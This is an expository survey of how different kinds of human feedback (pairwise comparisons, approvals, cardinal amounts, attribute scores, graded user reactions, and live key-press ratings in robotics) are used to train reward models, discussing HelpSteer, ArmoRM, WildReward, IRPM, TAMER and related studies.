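Comparisons keep the largest share of the information in ratings when the two answers are equally good. If the true difference in quality is as large as the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the scores, recording only which answer scored higher keeps 44% of the information. If the true difference is twice as large, it keeps only 13%, because raters then pick the better answer about 98% of the time and another comparison adds little. The calculation ignores the information that real ratings lose because raters have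 to round their scores and can't go above the top grade.

### Approvals from raters with different thresholds

A binary approval and a comparison each have two possible values, but an approval can carry much less information about the order of the items. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study raters who all agree on the order and make no mistakes. Each rater approves of every item above a personal threshold, which the developer doesn't know. A rater's approvals can distinguish two items only if their threshold lies between the two, so distinguishing close items takes many raters.

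To rank $n$ items almost perfectly, the number of raters must grow in proportion to $n^2$, while the number of comparisons need only grow as $n\log n$. With 100 items and 10,000 raters, the formula implies that about one neighbouring pair would remain unordered if qualities and thresholds have the same distribution. Sorting the same items takes fewer than 700 comparisons. Noise would change these numbers, and training a chatbot rarely requires a complete ranking, but a coarse scale can lose a lot of information even when raters make no mistakes.

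It also shows that differences in raters' severity can be useful, because raters with different thresholds can together produce a fine ranking. If every rater had the same threshold, approvals could only divide the items into two groups.

### When discarding information helps

The data-processing inequality concerns the best possible use of the data. If a developer's reward model is too simple to make that use, discarding part of the data can improve it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, consider scores whose expected value is

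$$f(x,y) + b(x),$$

where $f$ is a part the reward model can learn and $b$ is a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally. For example, people with medical worries might score all answers two points lower than people who want recipes. A reward model that can't represent this shift may distort its estimates of the answers to fit it.

Subtracting two scores for the same prompt removes the shift $b(x)$. The researchers prove that training on these differences eliminates the error from the shift, which can remain when a model fits the scores directly. But for linear reward models, neither method is always better. Subtracting also discards information, and the estimates can be noisier, depending on how features vary among answers to the same prompt. If the shifts are small or the model can represent them, fitting the scores directly may be better.

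### What comparisons cannot show

A thumbs-down on each of two answers shows that both are bad. A comparison between them can't show this because, as the first section explained, comparisons leave the overall level of the rewards for a prompt open. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating as a comparison between the answer and an imaginary item at the border between good and bad, a fixed point that ordinary comparisons lack.

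The absolute level that comparisons leave out matters when a system must decide whether to show an answer at all. Which policy is best depends on how a gain on one prompt weighs against a loss on another, not on that level.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons which record only the winner aren't enough to determine which model a developer would prefer. Two models might differ on two prompts, with model 1 better on a medical question and model 2 better on a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. They therefore produce the same comparisons, and any training method that relies on those comparisons will choose the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers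 would agree on those too.

The problem arises only if a model can't give the best answer to every prompt. If it could, knowing the best answer to each would be enough. In practice, training involves trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO, 27% of the 100 validation examples they tracked had a higher loss than at the start, even though the average loss fell.

An example from Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, shows how comparisons can favour the wrong approach. A model has three strategies, but it can't tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. With numbers that fit the example, the values of the answers are:

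| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is the best overall, but it loses to A on two of the three prompts. Standard RLHF amounts to giving each strategy a point for every rival it beats on each prompt, so A wins with 4 points, against 3 for C and 2 for B. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, it would be the worst strategy, but every comparison would come out the same, so even unlimited comparisons without errors cannot distinguish the two cases.

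Zhao and colleagues prove that this loss can be large. For any training method that uses only such comparisons, there are situations where the best achievable model outperforms the one the method produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They suggest that the problem affects reasoning in particular, because checking and revising one's work is often unnecessary on a single problem but valuable across many. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro compared pairs of correct solutions, it usually preferred the one without this backtracking.

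### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to collect cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one answer is. Five annotators read more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They did not actually pay. If $w$ is the stated amount for replacing answer $y$ with answer $y'$, the reward model minimises

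$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2.$$

The researchers also adapted DPO to use these amounts. Annotators reported that stating an amount made each judgement only about 6–10% slower.

The annotators judged pairs, so this is not an argument for Likert scales, which Whitfill and Slocum reject because a score of 5 isn't five times as good as a score of 1. Absolute ratings can show that both answers are bad, but they reveal trade-offs between prompts only if raters use the same scale of importance for every prompt. A rater who grades each answer by how well it does its own task could give a 1 to both a clumsy poem and dangerous medical advice. Money provides a common unit, but annotators may value it differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. Like z-scoring, this could erase real differences between annotators.

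In the study's most direct test, annotators said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33% of the time.

A second experiment replaced human judgements with exact reward differences from an existing reward model. The cardinal method achieved a 50% higher average reward, but this was close to a best case because its labels contained no human noise.

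The results with human data in ordinary chatbot training were much weaker. The implied rewards ranked the preferred answer higher in 51.6% of new pairs with cardinal training and 51.1% with DPO, both close to guessing. When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated amount, the gap widened, with 56.7% for cardinal training and 52.8% for DPO. Cardinal training did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which could be acceptable if style matters less. The theoretical case for recording the strength of preferences is therefore stronger than the evidence that these particular labels improve a chatbot.

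### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

Supporters of comparisons can reply that raters don't always agree, and that how often they choose one option over another shows how strong the preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1. If they choose C over D 88% of the time, it is 2, so the second improvement is worth twice as much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons with this kind of noise reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, which reveal only the order. If the noise assumption holds, the impossibility proofs above don't apply. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that, when a known model of this kind links preferences to rewards, one can convert learning from preferences into ordinary learning from rewards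 with little added difficulty.

The reply works only if how often people prefer one response measures how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, even though the medical choice matters far more. They also note that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. This objection is less serious, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs.

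The same frequencies are also compatible with different strengths of preference. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the model in which the probability of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values. Values of 3 and 1 then give a probability of 75%, and so do values of 30 and 10, although the first answer is better by 2 in one case and by 20 in the other. This version is the usual Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the value as the reward, so the two versions fit any set of comparisons equally well. The data can't show whether a developer should maximise the reward or its exponential, and the two can favour different policies.

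A perfect fit may not even reflect anyone's strength of preference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry model fits whenever the winners and losers for each prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. The reward it learns is then

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

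where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce the answer. This measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, not how much better it is. When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to the pairs that appear more often. The learned strengths then depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

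There is some evidence that the Bradley-Terry model fits real comparisons poorly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that raters can split evenly because they missed an important difference, not because the answers are about equally good. If some differences are harder to notice than others, the model can rank answers wrongly, and more data doesn't correct this. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, Xing found more circular preferences than chance would explain, and no single reward for each answer can represent these.

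Whitfill and Slocum's own evidence is less convincing. The amounts their annotators stated did not follow a logistic distribution, which they think the Bradley-Terry model requires. But the model assumes this only of the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, and their distribution combines many different pairs.

Even if the frequency of a preference is an unreliable guide to its strength, developers don't necessarily have to replace comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that a small number of cardinal judgements, growing only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, can keep the loss within a constant factor. People could make these judgements by flagging especially poor answers or stating how strong a few of their preferences are.

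## Reward models trained to predict scores

Raters often score several attributes of an answer, such as its helpfulness and its length. A reward model can learn all of these scores together if its last layer has one output for each attribute. If $h(x,y)$ is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, the last layer predicts the score for attribute $j$ with its own set of learned weights, $w_j$:

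$$\hat s_j(x,y) = w_j^{\top} h(x,y).$$

Training minimises the squared error, summed over the attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \big(\hat s_j(x,y) - s_j(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

If raters give an answer 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 2.5 and 2.2, the squared errors add 0.25 and 0.04 to the loss.

Longer answers tend to be better, so a reward model trained only on which answer raters preferred may learn to reward length itself. A model that predicts verbosity separately from helpfulness could avoid this by representing length without counting it as quality, but only if raters don't favour length when they score helpfulness.

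### From SteerLM to HelpSteer2

Score prediction became popular through SteerLM, a training method that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF. SteerLM first trains a model to predict attribute scores, then uses it to label a large set of existing answers. A language model learns to produce each answer from its prompt and scores, so the predicted scores serve as labels rather than as a reward to maximise. An optional last step trains the language model further on its own best outputs. To get a good answer, a developer asks the finished model for one with high scores.

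Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected ratings for this method at the chip company Nvidia. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, the overall quality of the answer
- correctness, which means including all the relevant facts without errors
- coherence, or clarity and consistency
- complexity, the amount of expertise needed to write the answer
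- verbosity, the amount of detail

The original SteerLM used an ordinary language model to predict the scores. The researchers replaced it with a model that has one numeric output per attribute, because this worked better.

Seven months later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a smaller dataset with more raters for each answer:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
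| Prompts | 10,459 | 10,681 |
| Rated answers | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Annotators | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Raters per answer | 1 | 3.41 on average |
| Correlation with helpfulness: correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

HelpSteer's annotators rated every answer independently. In HelpSteer2, each annotator rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which the researchers thought would calibrate the scores better. The ratings are still absolute, but the second answer may influence them.

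Raters' agreement on helpfulness in the first HelpSteer2 data was 0.47 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer. It reached 0.79 after they dropped the prompts where raters still differed by more than two points. Some of this increase was automatic, because discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement. The team discarded about half of all annotations, some of which may have reflected real differences of opinion.

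HelpSteer2 produced much better reward models than HelpSteer. RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, has 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. A reward model is right if it gives the good answer the higher reward. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The loss was the same, so the data must explain most of the gap, although HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger and more varied models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a larger model trained on HelpSteer2, scored 92.0% and led the benchmark in June 2024.

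The team also used the 70B reward model to train language models, with modest results. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scores answers from 1 to 10, reinforcement learning raised the average from 7.96 to 8.13, and a newer version of SteerLM raised it to 8.28. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 0.60 to 0.56.

Squared error is sensitive to mistakes in the scores. If an answer deserves a 4 but 10% of its ratings are accidental 0s, the prediction that minimises the loss is 3.6. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to look for wrong labels and flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, against 39% and 48% of two large datasets of human preferences. The gap may exaggerate the advantage of ratings. An answer can rightly win one comparison and lose another, so its label may look wrong when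 the tool considers the answer alone.

One way to handle noisy scores is to leave out a fixed share of the examples during training, specifically those whose scores fit badly with the model's predictions for similar answers. In the original experiments, this method beat earlier ways of handling noise, but it could discard a correct score for an unusual answer.

### Weighting the attributes

A policy can maximise only one number, so developers combine the predicted scores into a weighted sum. For the 70B model, Wang and colleagues used the weights in the table below. Their annotation guidelines include an example that shows how much these weights matter. The prompt is a paragraph about a pop song, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it contains religious comments. One answer is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Using the guidelines' scores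 in place of a model's predictions gives:

| | Weight | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 2 |
| **Reward** | | **7.6** | **6.7** |
| **Reward if verbosity had a weight of +0.40** | | **7.6** | **8.3** |

The one-word answer scores 0.9 higher than the longer one with the actual weights, but 0.7 lower if the weight on verbosity changes sign. A policy trained with the changed sign would learn to pad its answers, even though the raters found the short one more helpful.

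The 340B model had weights of 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. These also give "No" the higher score, but only because of the penalty on verbosity. Without it, the full sentence would score 6.17 and "No" 6.0, since the full sentence gains more from complexity than it loses from helpfulness.

The researchers searched for the best weights. For a simpler weighting used in training, they chose the values that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench's own prompts. If they chose the weights for the test in the same way, the score of 92.0% somewhat overstates performance.

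It is also unclear how much the extra attributes help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up with a newer Llama model, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that a reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes. Correctness nearly duplicated helpfulness in HelpSteer2, so the other attributes may have added little. A model that predicts only helpfulness also needs no weights to combine attribute scores into a reward.

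A single weight also can't favour the middle of a scale. HelpSteer2's verbosity scale runs from as short as possible (0) to very wordy (4), with 2 for an average length. A negative weight always favours the shorter answer, even when that answer leaves out something useful. With SteerLM, the researchers could instead ask for a verbosity of 2, which gave better answers than asking for 4.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, avoid this problem by scoring each extreme separately, with one item for overly harsh feedback and another for overly soft feedback. They turned a long document describing how Anthropic's Claude models should behave into 329 such items and used 89 in their experiments. Language models scored answers on each item and also ranked the answers overall. The researchers then fitted weights that predicted the rankings from the scores, and changed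 selected weights by hand.

The changes carried over to trained models. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Increasing the weight on conservative arguments and reducing it on liberal ones made all three models lean more conservative, including on political topics not in the training data. Increasing the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Separate scores let developers see such a trade-off, but developers still have to decide how to balance the two.

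### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights can be a poor fit for varied prompts. Safety should matter a great deal for a question about explosives and hardly at all for one about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore built ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses its weights for each prompt, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

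One reward model builds on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on comparisons. An added layer, trained on ratings from eight datasets, predicts scores for 19 attributes. A small second network takes the prompt as input and produces a weight $g_j(x)$ for each attribute. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

Since none of the weights can be negative, the network has no way to penalise verbosity. Most of the other attributes correlated with verbosity, so any mixture of them would have rewarded length. The researchers solved this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from every attribute before mixing them:

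$$R(x,y) = \sum_j g_j(x)\,\big(\hat s_j(x,y) - \lambda_j\,\hat s_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big).$$

They set each $\lambda_j$ so that the corrected attribute no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. If the $\lambda_j$ are positive, this has the same effect as a negative weight on verbosity. The correction removes the correlation only on average, so longer answers could still have an advantage on some kinds of prompt.

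Ratings don't show which attributes should matter for a given prompt, so the researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the weighting network on comparisons. ArmoRM therefore uses both ratings and comparisons. On a version of the RewardBench score that includes some older test sets, it reached 89.0%, close to the 89.3% of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is about 40 times larger. The comparison-trained model it started from scored 83.6%. The improvement could come from the ratings, the weighting network or the additional comparisons.

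### Grades without equal steps

Squared error treats the grades as equally spaced, because a prediction that is one grade too high adds the same loss anywhere on the scale. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness score of 2 means partially helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 extremely helpful. Training on these numbers implies that an answer with one 2 and one 4 is exactly as good as an answer with two 3s, though the descriptions of the grades give no reason to think so.

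The alternative is ordinal regression. Instead of predicting the grade directly, the model predicts the probability $p_k$ that the grade is higher than $k$, for every grade except the top one. On a scale from 1 to 4 it answers three yes-or-no questions: is the grade above 1, above 2 and above 3? If the rater's actual grade is $s$ and there are $K$ grades, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\mathbb{1}(s>k)\log p_k + \mathbb{1}(s\le k)\log(1-p_k)\Big],$$

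where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the grades enters this formula, so renaming the top grade from 4 to 10 would change nothing. The predictions then give an expected grade, which serves as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} p_k.$$

For example, suppose the model predicts that answer A has a 90% chance of a grade above 1, a 70% chance of a grade above 2 and a 20% chance of a grade above 3. Its expected grade is $1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8$. The corresponding probabilities of each grade, with those of a second answer, are:

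| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

However, taking the expected grade reintroduces the assumption of equal steps, because it averages the numbers 1 to 4. Training with squared error aims for the same average. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the two methods would agree on the reward for each answer. In practice they can differ, because they respond differently to limited or noisy data.

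The ordinal model has the lasting advantage of keeping the probability of each grade. If grade 1 means a disastrous answer, a developer might count it as −6 instead of 1. A's reward then falls from 2.8 to 2.1 while B's stays at 2.7, so B ranks higher. A squared-error model outputs only 2.8 and 2.7, so the developer can't work out the new rewards from its outputs.

Developers can also add probabilities to a squared-error model's predictions after training. For the newer version of SteerLM, Wang and colleagues used a fixed formula to spread each predicted score over the neighbouring grades. But two answers with the same predicted score get the same spread, even if raters agree about one and disagree about the other.

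Quantile regression learns the spread of scores from the data. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) uses it to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. For the 10th percentile, for instance, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is one point too high nine times as much as one that is a point too low. The loss is therefore lowest when only about 10% of scores fall below the prediction. A developer can use these predictions to train a policy to avoid answers that have a good average score but a substantial risk of a very low one. Percentiles also depend only on the order of the grades, as long as the developer doesn't average the percentiles.

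### WildReward

*WildReward* applies ordinal regression to the reactions of real users. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations in which clear feedback is rare. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of users' follow-up messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

A language model sorted the unambiguous reactions into four grades: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, which is debatable because users may also ask them when an answer is confusing.

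The researchers relabelled some neutral messages as positive if the user had praised another answer on the same topic within two turns, which added about 12,300 examples. They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained after the chatbot rightly refused a request.

A few systematically wrong labels can do much more damage than their number suggests. Those 572 labels are only 0.3% of the data, but with them the smaller of the two WildReward models correctly preferred a refusal to an unsafe answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. The correction also reduced the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

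Models trained on the same amount of data also did better when it came from ten times as many users.

One attraction of score-trained models is that their rewards should mean the same thing for every prompt. A developer who wants to discard all bad answers from a dataset can then use a single cut-off. According to Wang and colleagues in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, models trained on scores from 0 to 4 mostly stay within that range, so a prediction of 3 still means "mostly helpful". Their best model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, and these numbers have no meaning on their own. (The two types of training were about equally accurate on matched data.)

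*WildReward* tests this on 948 unseen conversations by checking how often an answer that got a positive reaction received a higher reward than an answer to a different prompt that got a negative one. The WildReward model did clearly better than several models trained on comparisons. However, the test favours it because the labels came from the same process as its training data. Its advantage may partly reflect a closer fit to what WildChat's users complain about.

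The researchers also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The language model generated eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when they used ArmoRM to select the pairs. Selecting pairs this way depends only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether rewards are comparable between prompts.

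### Writing a critique before the score

Generative reward models are language models that write a critique of an answer and then give it a numeric score. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, wanted one that scores a single answer at a time, but thought human scores were too expensive to collect at scale, so they trained it on comparisons instead.

For each pair in the data, the model writes four critiques of the winning answer and four of the losing one, seeing only one answer at a time. Each critique ends in a score from 0 to 10. A critique of the winner earns a reward of 1 if its score is above the loser's mean score, and a critique of the loser earns 1 if its score is below the winner's mean score. Otherwise, the reward is −1.

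Suppose the winner's scores are 8, 7, 5 and 8, with a mean of 7, and the loser's are 6, 4, 7 and 5, with a mean of 5.5. The critique that gave the winner a 5 and the one that gave the loser a 7 each get a reward of −1, and the other six get 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the critiques that got 1 more likely. If the human rater had called the winner "much better", a score would have to beat the other answer's mean by more than one point.

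The researchers also tried a reward, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, that kept growing with the gap between the scores. Training collapsed because the model could always increase its reward by pushing its scores further towards the extremes.

IRPM's training only compares answers to the same prompt, so, like Bradley-Terry training, it does not fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt. It therefore does not ensure that a 7 for a poem and a 7 for a medical answer mean the same thing. IRPM's instructions may help, because they describe what each score range means, such as 8 to 10 for an excellent answer.

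The researchers compared several methods on the same 21,000 comparisons, using the same 32-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average accuracy on two benchmarks from 2025, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 71.6% |
| IRPM | 77.1% |
| Generative model that sees both answers | 77.7% |

The squared-error result is weak evidence about training on real ratings, because the data contained only comparisons. Some of IRPM's advantage seems to come from the critiques, since an 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.0% accuracy with them and 71.6% when it produced only a score.

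Scoring answers separately still produces ties in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores for each answer reduced this to 0.5% and raised accuracy on a wider set of four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but it takes eight times as much computation. Scoring each answer once takes less computation than comparing answers. For eight answers to a prompt, IRPM needs eight evaluations, while RRM, which compares answers, needed 32 in the researchers' setup.

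### Results on newer benchmarks

RewardBench scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Many models exceed 90% on it, and a high score is a poor guide to performance on later tests. *WildReward* reports these results:

| Reward model | Main training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Scores, then comparisons | 90.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
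| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | Scores, then comparisons | 93.9 | 47.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Comparisons | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| WildReward, 8B | Graded user reactions | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognise the correct answer when style and length favour the wrong one. The 70B Nemotron model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, despite its 93.9% on RewardBench. WildReward had the lowest score on RewardBench and by far the highest on the hard part of RM-Bench. PPE compares reward models' choices with human votes and with checkable answers. WildReward did best on the checkable answers but not on the votes.

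These results don't prove that graded feedback is better than comparisons. WildReward builds on Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama models used for the other three, and a model that encodes more knowledge should be better at identifying correct answers. The two Llama models trained on scores did no better overall than the one trained on comparisons.

In the results that Song and colleagues compiled in 2026, partly from other papers and leaderboards, the highest overall averages came from models that reason in writing before they judge. J1, a 32-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly, averaged 81.8% over RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and PPE. IRPM, which scores one answer at a time, almost matched this with 81.4%, but only by averaging eight scores per answer, and it was still well behind J1 on RM-Bench, with 84.8% against 90.3%. IRPM had also learned from comparisons,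 not from human scores.

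## Ratings of behaviour in games and robotics

A robot or game-playing program, called an agent, makes a long series of choices rather than producing a single output like a chatbot's answer. At each step, it observes a state $s$, such as the position of its arm, and takes an action $a$. A rater can judge actions as they happen or judge a short recording, called a segment, as a whole.

### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict this feedback from the state and the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

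In the original experiments the model was linear. If $f(s,a)$ is a list of features describing the state and action, and $w$ is a list of weights, then $\hat H(s,a) = w^{\top} f(s,a)$. After feedback $h$, the weights change by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\, f(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Without a key press the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

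Standard reinforcement learning maximises the sum of future rewards, since a reward for winning may arrive long after the move that caused it. A TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that a good trainer thinks about an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. The agent also needs no special mechanism for trying new actions. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the feedback the agent predicts for it eventually falls below the feedback it predicts for another action, and the agent switches.

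In a fast task the agent may have taken several more actions by the time the trainer reacts. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a press among recent steps. If a step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share is the probability that the trainer's delay falls between the two:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(u)\,du.$$

Here $p$ is an assumed distribution of delays. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, and the three before it, counting back, get 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The update then uses the average of the steps' features, weighted by these percentages.

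Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, a game in which the player clears lines by fitting falling blocks together. The agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier method that learned without a trainer needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually played far better, and one cleared more than 580,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, TAMER also had its clearest advantage early in training.

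Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people rated the same step by a virtual dog an average of 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50 if the dog had previously behaved badly, but −10.8 if it had behaved well. Their training method, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour.

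Ratings were also inconsistent in a larger dataset, in which 50 people continuously scored agents learning three games. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that one person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, especially in the two more complex games. They attribute this to changing standards, but their plots don't show when the person gave each score, so some of the variation could be noise.

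Showing raters their earlier scores may help. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored whole attempts at a task while looking at four earlier attempts and their scores, and they could revise those earlier scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button, though only a few people took part.

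### Good or bad, or a score from 0 to 10

TAMER and similar methods can use numeric scores, but researchers have mostly tested them with two or three possible values, partly because they expected finer scores to be noisy. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this expectation in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* with 90 crowd workers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half judged each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

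The workers judged 200 clips. They weren't told that the second hundred repeated the first in the same order. The table shows how often they made the same judgement both times. The last column shows the agreement expected if they had chosen among the options at random with equal probability.

| Feedback | Agreement with oneself | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same score | 25.2% | 9.1% |
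| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as binary approvals if small differences count as agreement. Their tolerance of two points is generous, since a score of 5 then matches five of the 11 grades. Raters choosing at random would still agree less often under this rule than with two options, so the tolerance alone doesn't explain the result. Real raters favour some options over others, which raises chance agreement in both formats, and the researchers did not correct for this.

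The distribution of a person's feedback shifted significantly between the two halves for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave binary approvals. A typical person's scores also had a significantly different distribution from those of 84% of the other raters, compared with 58% for approvals. A finer scale makes such differences easier to detect, so these figures don't prove that scores contain less information about the robot. The two formats correlated about equally well with three measures of how good each action was, and each took just under half an hour.

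The researchers then developed STEADY, a method that turns each person's scores into weighted approvals and disapprovals. It assumes that the scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour they dislike. The method works as follows:

1. It divides the first 20 scores at their average, with higher scores in the positive group and the rest in the negative group.
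2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the values of one group, on average, to turn it into the other.
3. It gives the score a weight. The weight is above 1 if the score lies beyond its group's average, on the side away from the other group, and below 1 if it lies between the two averages.
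4. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, it moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive one, which reduces their overlap.

The agent then learns from the weight, which is made negative for scores in the negative group. If a lenient rater uses only grades from 6 to 10, a fixed cut-off at 5 would label everything good, whereas STEADY can treat a 6 as disapproval. Like subtracting a rater's mean, this could treat good behaviour as bad if everything the rater saw was good.

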